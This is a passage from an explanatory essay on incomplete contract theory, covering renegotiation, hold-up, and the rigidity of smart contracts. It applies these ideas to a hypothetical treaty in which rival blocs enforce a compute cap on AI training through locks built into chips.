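# Incomplete contracts and the rigidity of fully automated enforcement

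## What an incomplete contract is and what automatic enforcement changes

In economics and law, an incomplete contract is an agreement whose terms do not settle what should happen in every possible situation. A complete contract, its theoretical opposite, specifies rights and duties for every future state of the world. Economists use "contract" broadly, to include company charters and political constitutions as well as sales and leases. A contingency is a situation that may arise after the agreement is made and that affects what the parties should do. An incomplete contract leaves some contingencies for somebody to deal with when they arise.

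For most of history, one of the parties or a judge decided whether to enforce a contract. In automated enforcement, a machine detects a condition, applies a rule and carries out the consequence with no human decision in between. Programs that move money already work this way, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would build similar automatic locks into computer chips.

The formal study of incomplete contracts is about four decades old. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) dates his own start to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman asked why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Economists such as Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson had already written informally about the boundaries of firms. Hart recalls that the formal literature until then dealt only with complete contracts, although lawyers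 had long known that real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. The concept is still loosely defined. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, complained that the literature had no clear definition of it. Theorists, he wrote, recognised an incomplete contract when they saw one, and in their models they ruled out some contracts the parties could otherwise have written. One of his examples is the US State Department, whose mandate is "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States" and does not specify what the department should do in particular situations.

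### Why agreements have gaps

Theorists usually offer three reasons, which Tirole sets out side by side.

- Nobody foresees some contingencies. A restaurant's lease from 2015 probably has no term for a pandemic.
- The parties can foresee other contingencies in outline, but describing them all would cost too much. A firm that hires a sales agent cannot list every action the agent should take with every customer.
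- Some facts are plain to both parties, yet neither can prove them to an outsider. A laboratory and its client may both know that an invention is useless when a court has no means of establishing it.

The last of these rests on a distinction that the economists Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit to a 1986 paper by Grossman and Hart. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable only if someone can prove it to whoever enforces the agreement. A contract can make a payment depend directly on a verifiable fact, but a judge can't apply a clause that depends on a fact that is merely observable.

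In practice the reasons for incompleteness overlap, because a poor description of events can make it hard to prove what happened. Moore and Hart (1988) point out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the parties may be unable to describe the states of the world in enough detail for an outsider to verify later which one occurred.

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that such gaps need not do harm, even when the future is hard to describe or foresee, provided the parties can estimate how likely their various future payoffs are. Tirole illustrates this with a research contract, where the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe an invention before it exists. They agree that the researcher will describe the technique once the work is finished, and that the client will then either take it at a price fixed in advance or refuse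 it and pay nothing.

However, the contract also has to forbid any later deal. Otherwise a client who faces a high fixed price can refuse a useful invention and then buy it for less. Whether courts would uphold such a ban is disputed, and Tirole presents both sides as a dialogue. One speaker expects a court to allow any new bargain that benefits both parties. The other replies that courts that can commit to enforcing contracts could also commit to enforcing the ban.

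### How people fill them

Most economic models assume that the parties will bargain. Renegotiation means changing the terms by mutual consent after the agreement has begun, and Hart's example of it is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a contract for many years, fixing the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and the contract does not pin purity down. Ten years on, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. The two sides can renegotiate, but the plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can charge heavily for the switch. (Economists call this hold-up: using a later renegotiation to take part of the gain from an investment the other side has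 already made.)

The mine's owner is in a strong position because they hold the residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The contract doesn't specify which coal to dig, so the owner chooses. Grossman and Hart concluded that owning an asset means having this right. If the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, they could have ordered the low-ash coal.

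Courts can also fill gaps, and parties often draft with a court in mind. Sklaroff's 2017 law review comment, *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, discusses a clause requiring a sales agent to make "commercially reasonable efforts". The parties do not have to define good performance in advance for every market, because a judge can look back at what happened and decide. Sklaroff reports that courts are generally willing to interpret such phrases and seldom throw out a contract as too vague, but concedes that litigation is expensive and that judges often apply trade customs badly. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, notes that in many cases courts know too little to assess what the parties did. On his account, parties often write a simple contract, expect to renegotiate once they know what has happened, and rely on reputation, repeated dealings and reciprocity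 to keep each other honest.

Parties also sometimes choose not to pursue a breach. *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) treats this as a normal use of contracts, drawing on interviews with businessmen that the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published in 1963. The businessmen left a surprising amount of their dealings vague or unresolved, even with large sums at stake, because insisting on every detail could sour a relationship they hoped would last. Levy acknowledges that business contracts have probably become more careful since then. Written terms still matter when nobody invokes them, because both sides bargain knowing that one of them could go to court.

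Discretion is a person's power to decide a case differently from the written rule. A judge uses it when reading "reasonable" generously, and a supplier uses it when letting a late payment pass. People can also use discretion out of favouritism or weakness, which is one reason some have wanted to remove it through automation.

### What a machine takes over

In ordinary enforcement, according to Levy, a party wronged by a breach has to recognise and document the harm, establish that the other side is responsible, perhaps start legal proceedings, and then make sure the damages are paid. People can stop at any of these stages, and often do. Automated enforcement replaces these stages with three operations: sensing a condition, applying a rule and executing a consequence. Real devices blur the boundaries between these operations, but each one removes a different human decision.

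For example, Levy notes that some subprime car lenders have used starter interrupters, devices that remotely disable a car when the borrower falls behind on payments. Suppose such a device runs without anyone at the lender being involved.

The first step is sensing, in which the system registers that no payment arrived on the due date. Under the old arrangement, a clerk had to notice the missed payment and the lender had to choose whether to complain, a choice the automated system removes.

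Next, the system applies its rule that a missing payment counts as default. A person could ask whether the rule was meant to cover, for instance, a borrower whose bank had an outage that day, but the program can check only the date and the balance.

The penalty is carried out when the engine does not start. Nobody has to decide to impose it, so nobody can hold it back out of mercy or second thoughts. The lender no longer has to sue to get its remedy, while a borrower who thinks the shutdown was wrong has to seek redress afterwards, without a car. Levy thinks people with little money often depend on the cost of enforcement to protect them, although she grants that cheaper enforcement could also help poor claimants who cannot afford to sue.

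Partial automation is common. A speed camera, for example, detects the offence and applies the limit, but the driver can usually contest the fine before a human. The hard cases arise when all three operations are automated and run together quickly.

Replacing a judge with a machine matters for the theory of gaps because it changes which facts are verifiable, if "verifiable" means provable to the enforcer. Some facts become easier to prove, since a computer can count transactions or processor cycles more exactly than any witness. Others can no longer be proved, because a sensor cannot weigh testimony about a person's reasons.

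Code that nobody can stop also requires something close to a complete contract, which the parties usually cannot write. *Smart Contract Templates* (Clack, Bakshi and Braine, 2016) considers financial agreements that run on such code, with no "executive override". Lenders regularly let a client defer interest or take a payment holiday, but under unstoppable code they could do so only if someone had programmed that variation in advance. Where the parties have left a gap, the program treats the new case like the old ones unless someone programmed it to halt and wait for instructions.

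### Escrow, smart contracts and hardware rulesets

In escrow, the oldest of the relevant forms, a third party holds money or goods and releases them when stated conditions are met. Traditionally the third party is a person, who can hesitate over an unusual case, but software can hold and release the money or goods instead.

A smart contract does roughly that. It is a program on a blockchain, a transaction ledger that many computers maintain together, and it holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. Clack and colleagues use the term more widely, for any "automatable and enforceable agreement", including one that a court enforces, which is the kind they prefer. They also cite Mainelli and Milne's observation that fully automatic payment requires the parties to post collateral, which ties up money they could have used elsewhere. Code on a ledger also cannot control physical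 goods or anything else outside the network. Cases that the programmers missed have sometimes proved expensive.

Hardware rulesets would extend automated enforcement to computation by storing rules in AI chips that stop the chips from running forbidden computations. Escrow and smart contracts attach a financial consequence to what someone does, whereas a hardware ruleset would prevent the act. A ruleset can be designed to allow later changes if every state or bloc named as an approver adds its cryptographic signature.

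### Two blocs and a cap on training runs

In a hypothetical case, two rival blocs of states fear that very large AI systems will escape anyone's control, so they agree to cap the number of arithmetic operations that can go into training a single model. Neither bloc trusts the other's word or wants foreign inspectors in its data centres, so both install chips with a hardware ruleset. The chips count the operations in each training run and stop working on it when the count reaches the cap, so all three steps of enforcement happen inside the hardware.

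Two years later an unknown group releases self-spreading software that attacks power grids and hospitals in both blocs. Engineers on each side conclude that they can build a defence only with a model trained well above the cap. The agreement has no exception for this. Both governments want the larger training run, and each would let the other carry it out, but the chips block it.

Under an ordinary treaty, the governments could have solved the problem within about a day. They could have amended the cap by telephone, or one could have gone ahead while the other chose not to object. With the locks in place, neither consent nor tolerance has any effect unless the governments can transmit it to the chips.

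This case has each source of gaps. The negotiators may never have imagined such an attack. If they had, they would have struggled to describe which runs count as "defensive", since the same model might find weaknesses in order to repair them or to exploit them. Even with a good description in the text, a chip that counts operations cannot establish what a run is for, however obvious the purpose is to both governments. The treaty would have left residual control, the right to decide the uncovered case, with the governments. Now it belongs to whoever can change the ruleset, and if nobody can, the cap applies by default.

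The same rigidity can be useful if the facts change slightly. Suppose that only one bloc reports an attack, and the other suspects a pretext for getting ahead. A cap that could be lifted with a convincing story would then offer little protection, and the suspicious bloc will be glad that the chips enforce the cap whatever its rival claims. Contract theorists developed their ideas for firms and courts, and little published work applies them to agreements about AI, so the analogy between coal mines and chips could fail at some points.

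The case raises the question of how much power people should keep to change or suspend an agreement that machines enforce. One position is to let the parties renegotiate, overlook a breach or ask a judge when the text doesn't cover a situation. Sklaroff and Levy defend this flexibility against smart contracts, and *Smart contracts and transaction costs* adds that traditional contracts may be cheaper because agreements need adapting. The opposite position is to bind irrevocably, on the ground that a promise open to later bargaining invites hold-up and fails just when a party would gain by breaking it. A compromise is to bind by machine but fix a human procedure for change in advance. Such a procedure is a human escape valve, meaning any built-in way for people to pause, override, amend or leave an automatically enforced agreement. It might be an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its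 duties under stated conditions, often with a penalty. It might include a time lock, a compulsory delay between the decision to act or amend and its taking effect. With full freedom to revise, the two governments could lift the cap the same afternoon, for a good reason or a bad one. Under an irrevocable rule, the chips stay locked even if both governments want to release them. Under a fixed procedure, the larger run begins once both approvers have signed and any delay has passed, which may or may not be soon enough for the hospitals.

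## The case for leaving room to revise

Defenders of flexible agreements argue that when a contract has no term for the situation at hand, the parties can still talk to each other. If they can strike a new bargain, the gap need not lead to a bad result. Automatic enforcement can prevent this renegotiation, and on this view it makes gaps in a contract more harmful.

### Control over what the contract leaves out

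Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, illustrate residual control rights with a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The contract has no term for a second print run. If new information makes a second run profitable, whoever owns the printing press has the right to decide on it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra copies would bring the publisher $10,000 and cost $4,000 to print. If the printer owns the press he can refuse, so the publisher has to offer him part of the $6,000 gain, and an even split would put the price at $7,000. If the publisher owns the press, she can order the run and keep the whole gain. The copies get printed either way, because the two of them would otherwise throw away $6,000. Grossman and Hart put the point generally. When both sides know the same facts, "costless recontracting will always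 lead to an ex post efficient allocation", whoever owns the asset. ("Ex post" here means after events have become known.)

Their model also gives a reason to wait. The parties sign a contract, each invests in the relationship, and later they learn the state of the world and choose what to produce. Nobody could describe the right choice in advance for every possible state, but once the state is known, only a few aspects of the choice matter, and these are easy to write down. The two blocs with a cap on training runs are in much the same position. Their negotiators would have had to describe every emergency that might justify a larger run, whereas the governments facing the attack have to describe only one.

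Ownership still affects what people do beforehand. A publisher who expects to hand over half the gain from a second run has less reason to promote the book. In the model, the parties therefore assign ownership so that it distorts these early investments as little as possible. Hart and John Moore's 1990 article, "Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm", extended the theory from owners to employees. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, calls the original article a masterpiece.

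Moore and Hart observed in 1988 that the parties to a contract can partly make up for its gaps by including a way to revise its terms.

The efficiency result depends on strong assumptions. Grossman and Hart note that when renegotiation is costly, the outcome can be inefficient even after everyone knows the facts. They also assume that both sides have the same information, which would not hold if one bloc doubted that the other had really suffered an attack. Finally, they assume that the parties can carry out any new deal they make. Irrevocable locks in the two blocs' chips would take away that ability. This is an inference from a theory about firms, but it relies only on the idea that two parties who both want a change are usually better off if they can make it.

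### What vague and unenforced terms save

Sklaroff argues for leaving room to revise on grounds of cost. Precise terms take research and negotiation. When the future is uncertain, they take more of both, and the parties are more likely to get them wrong. A mistaken term gives the party it hurts a reason to breach the contract or to claim in bad faith that it was defective. Leaving the matter out saves drafting but makes later litigation more expensive.

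A vague standard such as "commercially reasonable efforts" is the middle course. The parties can limit the risk that a court will misread it, for instance by stating their business goals or naming the industry whose practices should count. Two firms in the same trade may not agree on exactly what its customs are, but they usually understand them similarly enough to do business. Writing the customs down would take a long time and could start a quarrel about cases that may never come up.

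Choosing not to enforce a term saves money in another way. Sklaroff imagines a vendor who ships poor-quality goods and, to keep the customer, offers her an extra 60 days to pay. Under an ordinary contract, they can amend the document or agree over the phone. Under a smart contract without a term for this, they have to draft a new contract, which raises new questions, such as what happens if the next shipment is bad too.

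The programmers could include a renegotiation function from the beginning. Sklaroff replies that this only moves the cost from the middle of the contract to the drafting stage. That is persuasive for functions that deal with particular events, such as late payment after a bad delivery, but much less so for a general function that lets both parties replace the program by signing together, since nobody has to predict anything to write it.

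Sklaroff still sees a role for enforcement. He cites research suggesting that firms relying on loose personal commitments can end up in more disputes because they misunderstand what they owe each other. He calls it "inherently valuable" to have a document that the parties could take to court but do not have to.

Sklaroff uses a lawsuit between two blockchain companies as an example. R3, a software consortium, agreed to help Ripple, a payments company, develop its business in return for an option to buy five billion units of Ripple's currency, XRP, at $0.0085 each. The price rose to about $0.20, making the option worth roughly a billion dollars. Ripple then claimed that R3 had failed to negotiate in good faith over a longer-term partnership, and R3 insisted that Ripple had no right to cancel. Some commentators wondered why two companies that promoted blockchains had not used a smart contract.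 Sklaroff answers that the currency's value was too volatile, and that nobody can translate "good faith" into code. R3 could have exercised a coded option instantly, so Ripple would have had to define in advance every way R3 might let it down.

Levy points to contract terms that the parties never expect a court to enforce. In SCL's *Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2018), a summary of her earlier paper, she mentions couples who write a financial penalty for infidelity into a prenuptial agreement. Most courts refuse to enforce such clauses, but the couple has still made clear what each expects of the other. Employers also use non-compete clauses that are broader than the law allows, and employees who don't know this tend to obey them. Levy acknowledges that the practice can make an unequal relationship worse. But she thinks both sides can benefit when they want to commit to a norm without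 an automatic consequence. If a program executes every term, the parties have to leave such a clause out or accept the penalty.

### Electronic data interchange

Businesses had already tried to replace paper contracts with code. Sklaroff traces these efforts to a Boston-area lawyer whose attempt to standardise contract terms led IBM to start a law and computers division in 1969. This work led to electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one firm's computer sends orders and invoices directly to another's in a standard format. By the early 1990s, about 15,000 firms in thirty countries used it. The systems could respond to events that the firms had specified in advance, such as late or defective deliveries. Enthusiasts expected that computers would soon negotiate with each other and that precise rules would remove the ambiguities that lead to lawsuits.

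Commentators later pointed out that in about forty years no reported case had involved a contract formed by EDI. Some credited the precision of the code, but Sklaroff thinks the better explanation is that EDI left people in charge. Two firms usually built a system together after they had come to trust each other, and they could modify it cheaply. Managers could adjust terms or make a concession without calling a lawyer. Many firms also signed ordinary written agreements governing how they would use the system.

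The history of electronic data interchange (EDI) is weaker evidence than Sklaroff suggests. The lack of lawsuits has several possible explanations. One, which Sklaroff himself mentions, is that each firm had invested in equipment that worked only with its partner, so suing meant writing off the investment. That pressure was strongest when a small supplier had connected itself to a powerful customer. It is also unclear whether firms chose to keep human judgment, because the technology of the time could not have replaced it. Sklaroff concedes in a footnote that EDI built with today's technology would have had the same weaknesses as smart contracts. The history does show that firms can automate the routine part of a relationship and gain from it while people keep the power to change the terms.

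### Adapting to events

In *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, Vatiero uses transaction cost economics, the study of what it costs to make, monitor and adjust agreements. Supporters say smart contracts lower these costs by preventing hold-up, since nobody can threaten to deviate from code. Vatiero accepts this but objects that this inability to deviate also blocks changes that would leave everyone better off.

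His example is a rented car with an immobiliser controlled by a smart contract. The car's owner has an accident at work and needs to get to hospital. The renter wants to drive him there, but her digital wallet holds too little money and the car won't start. Both want to depart from the contract, but they can do so only by taking the time to make a new one. With an ordinary contract, they would drive off and sort out the payment later. If the case went to court, the judge would probably excuse the missed payment on the ground of *force majeure*, an event beyond a party's control.

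Vatiero illustrates the value of a judge's hindsight with a dispute between two American companies, Alcoa and Essex, whose contract tied the price to a wholesale index for industrial commodities. In 1973 and 1974 oil prices rose steeply, and electricity prices with them, so Alcoa's costs went up much faster than the index. The court ruled for Alcoa, holding that the parties had meant the clause to track Alcoa's actual costs, whereas automated enforcement would have kept applying the indexed price. Vatiero considers the ruling an efficient repair of the contract, although Essex might fairly have complained that it lost the price it had bargained for.

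He grants that courts are slow and expensive, and that judges can struggle to tell an honest request for relief from an attempt at hold-up. He concludes that in countries where courts work badly, rigid code may be cheaper, even counting the effort of writing it. He also notes that the case for ordinary contracts gets stronger as the duration grows, because the parties can foresee less of what will happen in ten years than in ten days.

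### Terms that nobody wrote down

Courts and customs repair contracts after something has gone wrong, and they also give people a shared idea of what a contract requires before anyone disputes it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes how this works while discussing the different problem of how designers can specify what an AI system should do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, that she might get a bad reputation, and that she would feel ashamed. They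 treat these expectations as implied terms, which are part of the contract although nobody wrote them down.

Implied terms protect the worker as well. She can assume that she needn't finish the job if her employer locks her out of the building. Someone who promises to deliver peas next Tuesday has not promised to deliver them if a hurricane destroys the crop. Both sides can roughly predict how outside law and custom will fill the gaps, so they are willing to sign a short contract. In the paper's words, "This external normative infrastructure makes rational incomplete contracting possible."

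It is hard for the designer to write a rule about vases because the right treatment of the vase depends on the circumstances. Few people would care about a broken vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, but those patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a complete list of a community's norms as impossible to write as a complete contract.

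A chip that counts operations is in much the same position as the robot. Diplomats negotiating an ordinary treaty could reasonably assume that nobody would hold a state to the cap while its hospitals were failing, and they might not write that exception down. The chip would then enforce the cap anyway, because it has only the number to apply. The paper does not discuss treaties or hardware locks, so this comparison extends its argument. Whether an AI system could learn to supply the missing terms is a separate question.

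The paper also notes that even parties who could write a fuller agreement today may do better to wait if they expect to learn something important. An agreement about a technology that its own developers struggle to predict seems a good candidate for this. (Hart and Moore themselves later argued that flexible terms have a cost of their own, since each side may feel short-changed by what the other does with them.)

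### The cost of a rigid cap

Some invented figures for the two blocs illustrate the argument. In ordinary times, the cap on training runs is worth 100 to them together. With probability *q*, a case arises that the negotiators did not foresee, such as the attack on power grids. The joint value is then −150 if the chips stay locked and 40 if the governments can renegotiate. Renegotiation does not restore the full 100 because the attack does damage while the governments talk and prepare the larger run.

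The expected value of each arrangement is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

- Rigid cap: 100 × (1 − *q*) − 150 × *q* = 100 − 250*q*
- Cap revised only when needed: 100 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q* = 100 − 60*q*

The difference between them is 190*q*, which is the expected value of being able to revise.

| Chance of an unforeseen case | Rigid cap | Revisable cap | Gain from revision |
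|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5 | 99.4 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 75 | 94 | 19 |
| 40% | 0 | 76 | 76 |

At a probability of 1%, the rigid cap loses very little, and a bloc that disliked negotiating might reasonably prefer it. At 40%, the rigid cap is worth nothing on average. The revisable cap does better at every probability above zero, but only because the calculation assumes that neither bloc reopens the agreement without a good reason. Defenders of irrevocable commitments doubt that assumption.

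The joint value of 40 also doesn't show how the blocs divide it. If the locked cap would cost each of them 75, and they split the gain of 190 from renegotiating equally, each ends up with 20. Suppose instead that the attack mostly hits one bloc, so that the locked cap would cost it 120 and its rival only 30. After the same equal split, the first bloc is at −25 and the second at 65. The total is still 40, as in the case of the printer and the publisher, but the bloc under attack has done much worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit Hart with the insight that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the new one. States that think they are the likelier victims therefore have reason to care what the cap does by default, even if they are confident they could renegotiate it.

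### When rigid terms are cheap

One objection is that most transactions are nothing like this cap, and rigid terms do them almost no harm. Defenders of flexibility largely agree. Sklaroff thinks smart contracts are feasible for the simplest transactions, where the parties can fully define performance or will never need to change the terms. They can also make possible deals that are too small to justify a legal document. In her SCL article, Levy says a stock trade suits automation better than a personal service does, partly because a computer can verify the events around the trade.

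In the formula, a stock trade has a tiny *q* because it leaves little time for anything unforeseen to happen. The loss in a missed case is usually small too, because if the program charges the wrong price, somebody can pay the difference afterwards. A vending machine sale is even simpler. The argument for room to revise is strong only where a bad surprise is both likely enough and harmful enough to matter.

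An AI agreement is likely to have both. It would have to last for years, and if an unforeseen case has a 3% chance of arising each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 26%. With the figures above, the rigid cap would then be worth 35 and the revisable one about 84. The harm would also be hard to undo, since compensating a hospital later would not give it power when it needed it.

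The parties cannot fully define performance either. They care about dangerous systems, and use the number of operations as a stand-in because chips can count it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, a fixed cap may let dangerous models through. If safety methods improve, the cap may block work that has become harmless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related problem from the economics of incentives, in which teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on what nobody measures. A cap on operations could similarly push developers towards whatever the chips don't count.

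The objection still has some force. Levy suggests asking whether the parties expect to go on dealing with each other, whether their environment is changing, whether they trust each other and whether they belong to the same community. Rival blocs will be dealing with each other for decades in a fast-moving field, which favours flexibility. But they don't trust each other, which counts against relying on informal understandings. They are also unlikely to accept a court with the power to compel them, so they come close to Vatiero's exception for places where legal enforcement is poor. And hostile governments share fewer customs like the one by which a worker knows to walk around a vase.

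The arguments that depend on judges and shared norms therefore carry over badly from commerce to this kind of agreement, but revision by mutual consent carries over better. Two governments that both want the cap lifted can agree to lift it without a judge or much trust, but they need hardware that allows the change.

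## The case for commitments that cannot be reopened

A party that expects the other side to reopen the terms may never make the investment that the agreement depends on. Allowing revision by mutual consent can therefore do harm before any revision takes place, even though neither side has to accept a change that leaves it worse off.

### Hold-up in numbers

Suppose one of the two blocs must refit its data centres with locks before the cap on training runs can work. The refit costs it 10. The locks create a joint gain of 16, because both blocs can then rely on the cap. The locks have no other use. The blocs agree that the one doing the work will receive 13 of the 16, partly through trade concessions from its rival, so each would come out 3 ahead.

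Once the locks are in place, the rival threatens to walk away unless the terms are reopened. The 10 spent on the locks can't be recovered, so the two sides now bargain over the full 16, and if they have equal bargaining power, each gets 8. The bloc with the locks accepts because 8 is better than nothing, but having spent 10, it ends up with a loss of 2. A government that expects this won't install the locks, and the blocs miss out on a net gain of 6.

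Requiring mutual consent gives no protection here, because both governments would have agreed to the new terms. A promise of 13 that the rival could not reopen would have been enough.

The same thing can happen when both parties invest. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, give an example with invented figures in which Apple buys phone glass from Corning. The glass is worth $32 to Apple, or $40 if Apple spends $5 on a phone that makes better use of it. It costs Corning $16 to make, or $10 if Corning spends $5 on its production process. Both investments are worth making, and together they give a surplus of 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = $20. But if the companies will later renegotiate the price and split any extra gain equally, Apple can expect only $4 of the $8 it adds and Corning only $3 of the $6 it saves. So neither spends the $5, and the surplus is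 $16.

### The fishermen at Pyramid Harbor

The standard legal example is *Alaska Packers Assn. v. Domenico*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1902. In the spring of 1900, a group of men signed contracts in San Francisco to fish for a salmon cannery at Pyramid Harbor, Alaska. Each would get $50 for the season and two cents for every red salmon he helped catch. The company had about $150,000 invested in the cannery. In May, as the short season opened, the men stopped work and demanded $100 instead of $50. The company could not find replacements in such a remote place, so after a few days its superintendent signed new terms, though he later testified that he had told the men he had no authority to do so. When they returned to San Francisco, the company paid only the original wage.

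The trial court ruled for the fishermen, but the appeals court reversed. The appeals judges relied on the doctrine of consideration, under which a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return. The men had offered nothing except the work they already owed. The court wrote that letting them recover would be "to offer a premium upon bad faith".

The men said that the company had given them bad nets, which would make their demand a response to changed circumstances. The trial judge did not believe them. Threedy's *A Fish Story* (2001) shows that he thought it self-evident that a cannery wants as many fish as possible, so he saw no motive for supplying poor nets. He did not consider that there might be more fish than the cannery could handle, or that the company was cutting corners on equipment. In a passage reprinted in H2O's *A note about Alaska Packers v. Domenico*, Threedy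 also suggests that there may have been an innocent misunderstanding, in which the nets suited that particular harbour but most of the men, who were new to Alaska and spoke little English, wrongly thought them inadequate.

Holden and Malani are less sympathetic to the fishermen. They point out that if the company had wanted a smaller catch, it could have hired fewer men and saved on fares, and that the catch that year was exceptionally large. They add that the men seem to have learned on arrival that other fishermen were earning twice as much. But the company belonged to a group of canneries that insured each other, and it could buy fish from local Native American tribes, so it may have been less helpless than the appeals court thought. Scholars still can't say with confidence whether this was hold-up.

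American courts have since largely abandoned the rule that decided the case. The rule blocked sensible changes as well as extortion, and parties could get around it by adding a token payment. Courts now ask whether one side made an improper threat, whether it acted in good faith, or whether circumstances changed unexpectedly. Holden and Malani object that these tests depend on facts the parties often cannot prove. The legal scholar Christine Jolls has proposed that courts enforce clauses forbidding any later modification. Such clauses would be easy to apply, but they would rule out changes that both sides need.

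Two rival blocs would be in a worse position than the cannery, because no court could undo a bargain made under pressure. They would have to build any protection from hold-up into the agreement.

### The price of openness in ordinary times

The earlier comparison of a rigid and a revisable cap assumed that the governments would reopen the agreement only in a real emergency. On that assumption, the revisable cap was worth 100 − 60*q*, where *q* is the chance of a case the negotiators did not foresee, and it was worth more than the rigid cap whenever *q* was above zero.

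If either bloc could reopen the terms at any time, fear of hold-up could stop investments like the locks. Suppose the cap depends on five such investments, each with a net gain of 6, and none is made. The joint value in ordinary times then falls from 100 to 70. I assume the value in an emergency stays at 40, which favors the open cap. The open cap is then worth 70 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q* = 70 − 30*q*, and the rigid cap is worth 100 − 250*q*. The two are equal when 30 = 220*q*, so the rigid cap does better when *q* is below about 0.14.

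| Chance of an unforeseen case | Rigid cap | Cap open at any time | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5 | 69.7 | Rigid, by 27.8 |
| 10% | 75 | 67 | Rigid, by 8 |
| 40% | 0 | 58 | Open, by 58 |

The break-even point depends on how much hold-up discourages investment. If the loss in ordinary times is *L*, the rigid cap wins when *q* is below *L* / (190 + *L*). With a loss of 10, the threshold drops to 5%. Holden and Malani likewise say that the parties should lock in their original contract only if they expect to lose more from hold-up than from inflexibility.

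A short irrevocable commitment is much easier to defend than a long one, because an unforeseen case has less time to arise. If such a case has a 3% chance of arising each year, the chance that it has arisen is about 11% after four years and 14% after five. With these figures, a rigid cap is better for an agreement of up to four years, and an open one is slightly better at five. The figures are invented, so the five-year mark is only illustrative.

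Neither arrangement comes near 100 − 60*q*, the value of a cap that the blocs reopen only when they should. Much of contract theory since the late 1980s has been about how to achieve something close to that value.

### Plans that look wrong later

Hold-up requires an opponent who exploits an investment. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem that can defeat a government even without an opponent. They called it time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today may not look best when the time comes to carry it out.

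"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, and nobody would if they believed the government would never pay for flood defences. But once houses exist, protecting them is worth the money. People who expect a sensible government to change its mind therefore build there, and the government ends up paying for the defences. Patents are another example. Once something has been invented, society gains by letting everyone use it freely, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would discourage future inventors. In both cases, a government that chooses the best action at each moment gets a worse result than one that follows a rule.

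The cap on training runs could have the same problem, although Kydland and Prescott were writing about economic policy. Suppose a developer in each bloc builds a data centre far larger than the cap allows, betting that the governments will not let so much expensive equipment stand idle. Once the data centres are built, both governments may prefer to raise the cap. If the chips could not accept a higher limit, the developers would have had no reason to build on that scale. This case is awkward for defenders of flexibility, who treat both parties' agreement to a change as good evidence that it is an improvement.

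### Contracts that control the bargaining

Economists have proposed several contracts that would protect investments without forbidding every change. Each of them fixes in advance how the parties will bargain.

Under the option contract proposed by Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt (1995), the seller receives a basic payment whatever happens and may deliver the good for an additional price fixed at the start. Suppose that price is $16 in Holden and Malani's example. If Corning invests $5 and its cost falls from $16 to $10, it still receives $16 on delivery and keeps the whole $6 saving, which more than covers its investment. Apple pays the same amount whether or not it has invested, so it keeps the whole $8 that its own $5 investment adds.

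The parties may still renegotiate. After they learn the value and the cost, each can send the other a letter offering new prices, and either can show a court the letter it received. If the fixed price is too low for the seller to deliver, the buyer will offer just enough to cover her cost and keep the rest of the gain. The scheme works only if a court can verify delivery and will enforce a payment that depends on it.

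Under the scheme of Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey (1994), known as renegotiation design, one party can always insist on a trade that the contract fixes in advance. The other may make one take-it-or-leave-it offer to replace that trade.

Holden and Malani set the default so that Corning can demand a payment of $23⅓ for a trade that happens with probability 5/6. (For a large order, this is much like selling five-sixths of it.) The fraction comes from Corning's investment. Cutting the production cost by $6 saves 5/6 × 6 = $5 under the default trade, exactly what the investment costs. Corning's payoff is therefore the same in both cases:

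- If it invests: 23⅓ − (5/6 × 10) − 5 = $10
- If it does not invest: 23⅓ − (5/6 × 16) = $10

Corning is willing to invest, and would prefer to if the default were slightly larger. Apple then offers to buy the full unit on terms that leave Corning with the same $10. Since Apple keeps everything above that, it gets the full $8 from its own investment and spends the $5. The total surplus is back at $20, even though the contract doesn't specify the investments.

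Other schemes try to make private knowledge verifiable. Both companies know what the glass is worth to Apple, but a court does not. Eric Maskin showed in the 1970s that a contract could require each company to announce the value, and fine both heavily if their announcements differ. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its answer alone, but telling the same lie is also an equilibrium.

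John Moore and Rafael Repullo (1988) removed the false equilibrium by letting the parties move in turn. In Holden and Malani's version, Apple announces a value of either $40 or $32 and pays that price, unless it says $32 and Corning challenges it. After a challenge, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Apple pays a fine of $30 to a third party.
2. Apple may buy the glass for $22.
3. If Apple buys, Corning collects the $30 from the third party as well as the $22.
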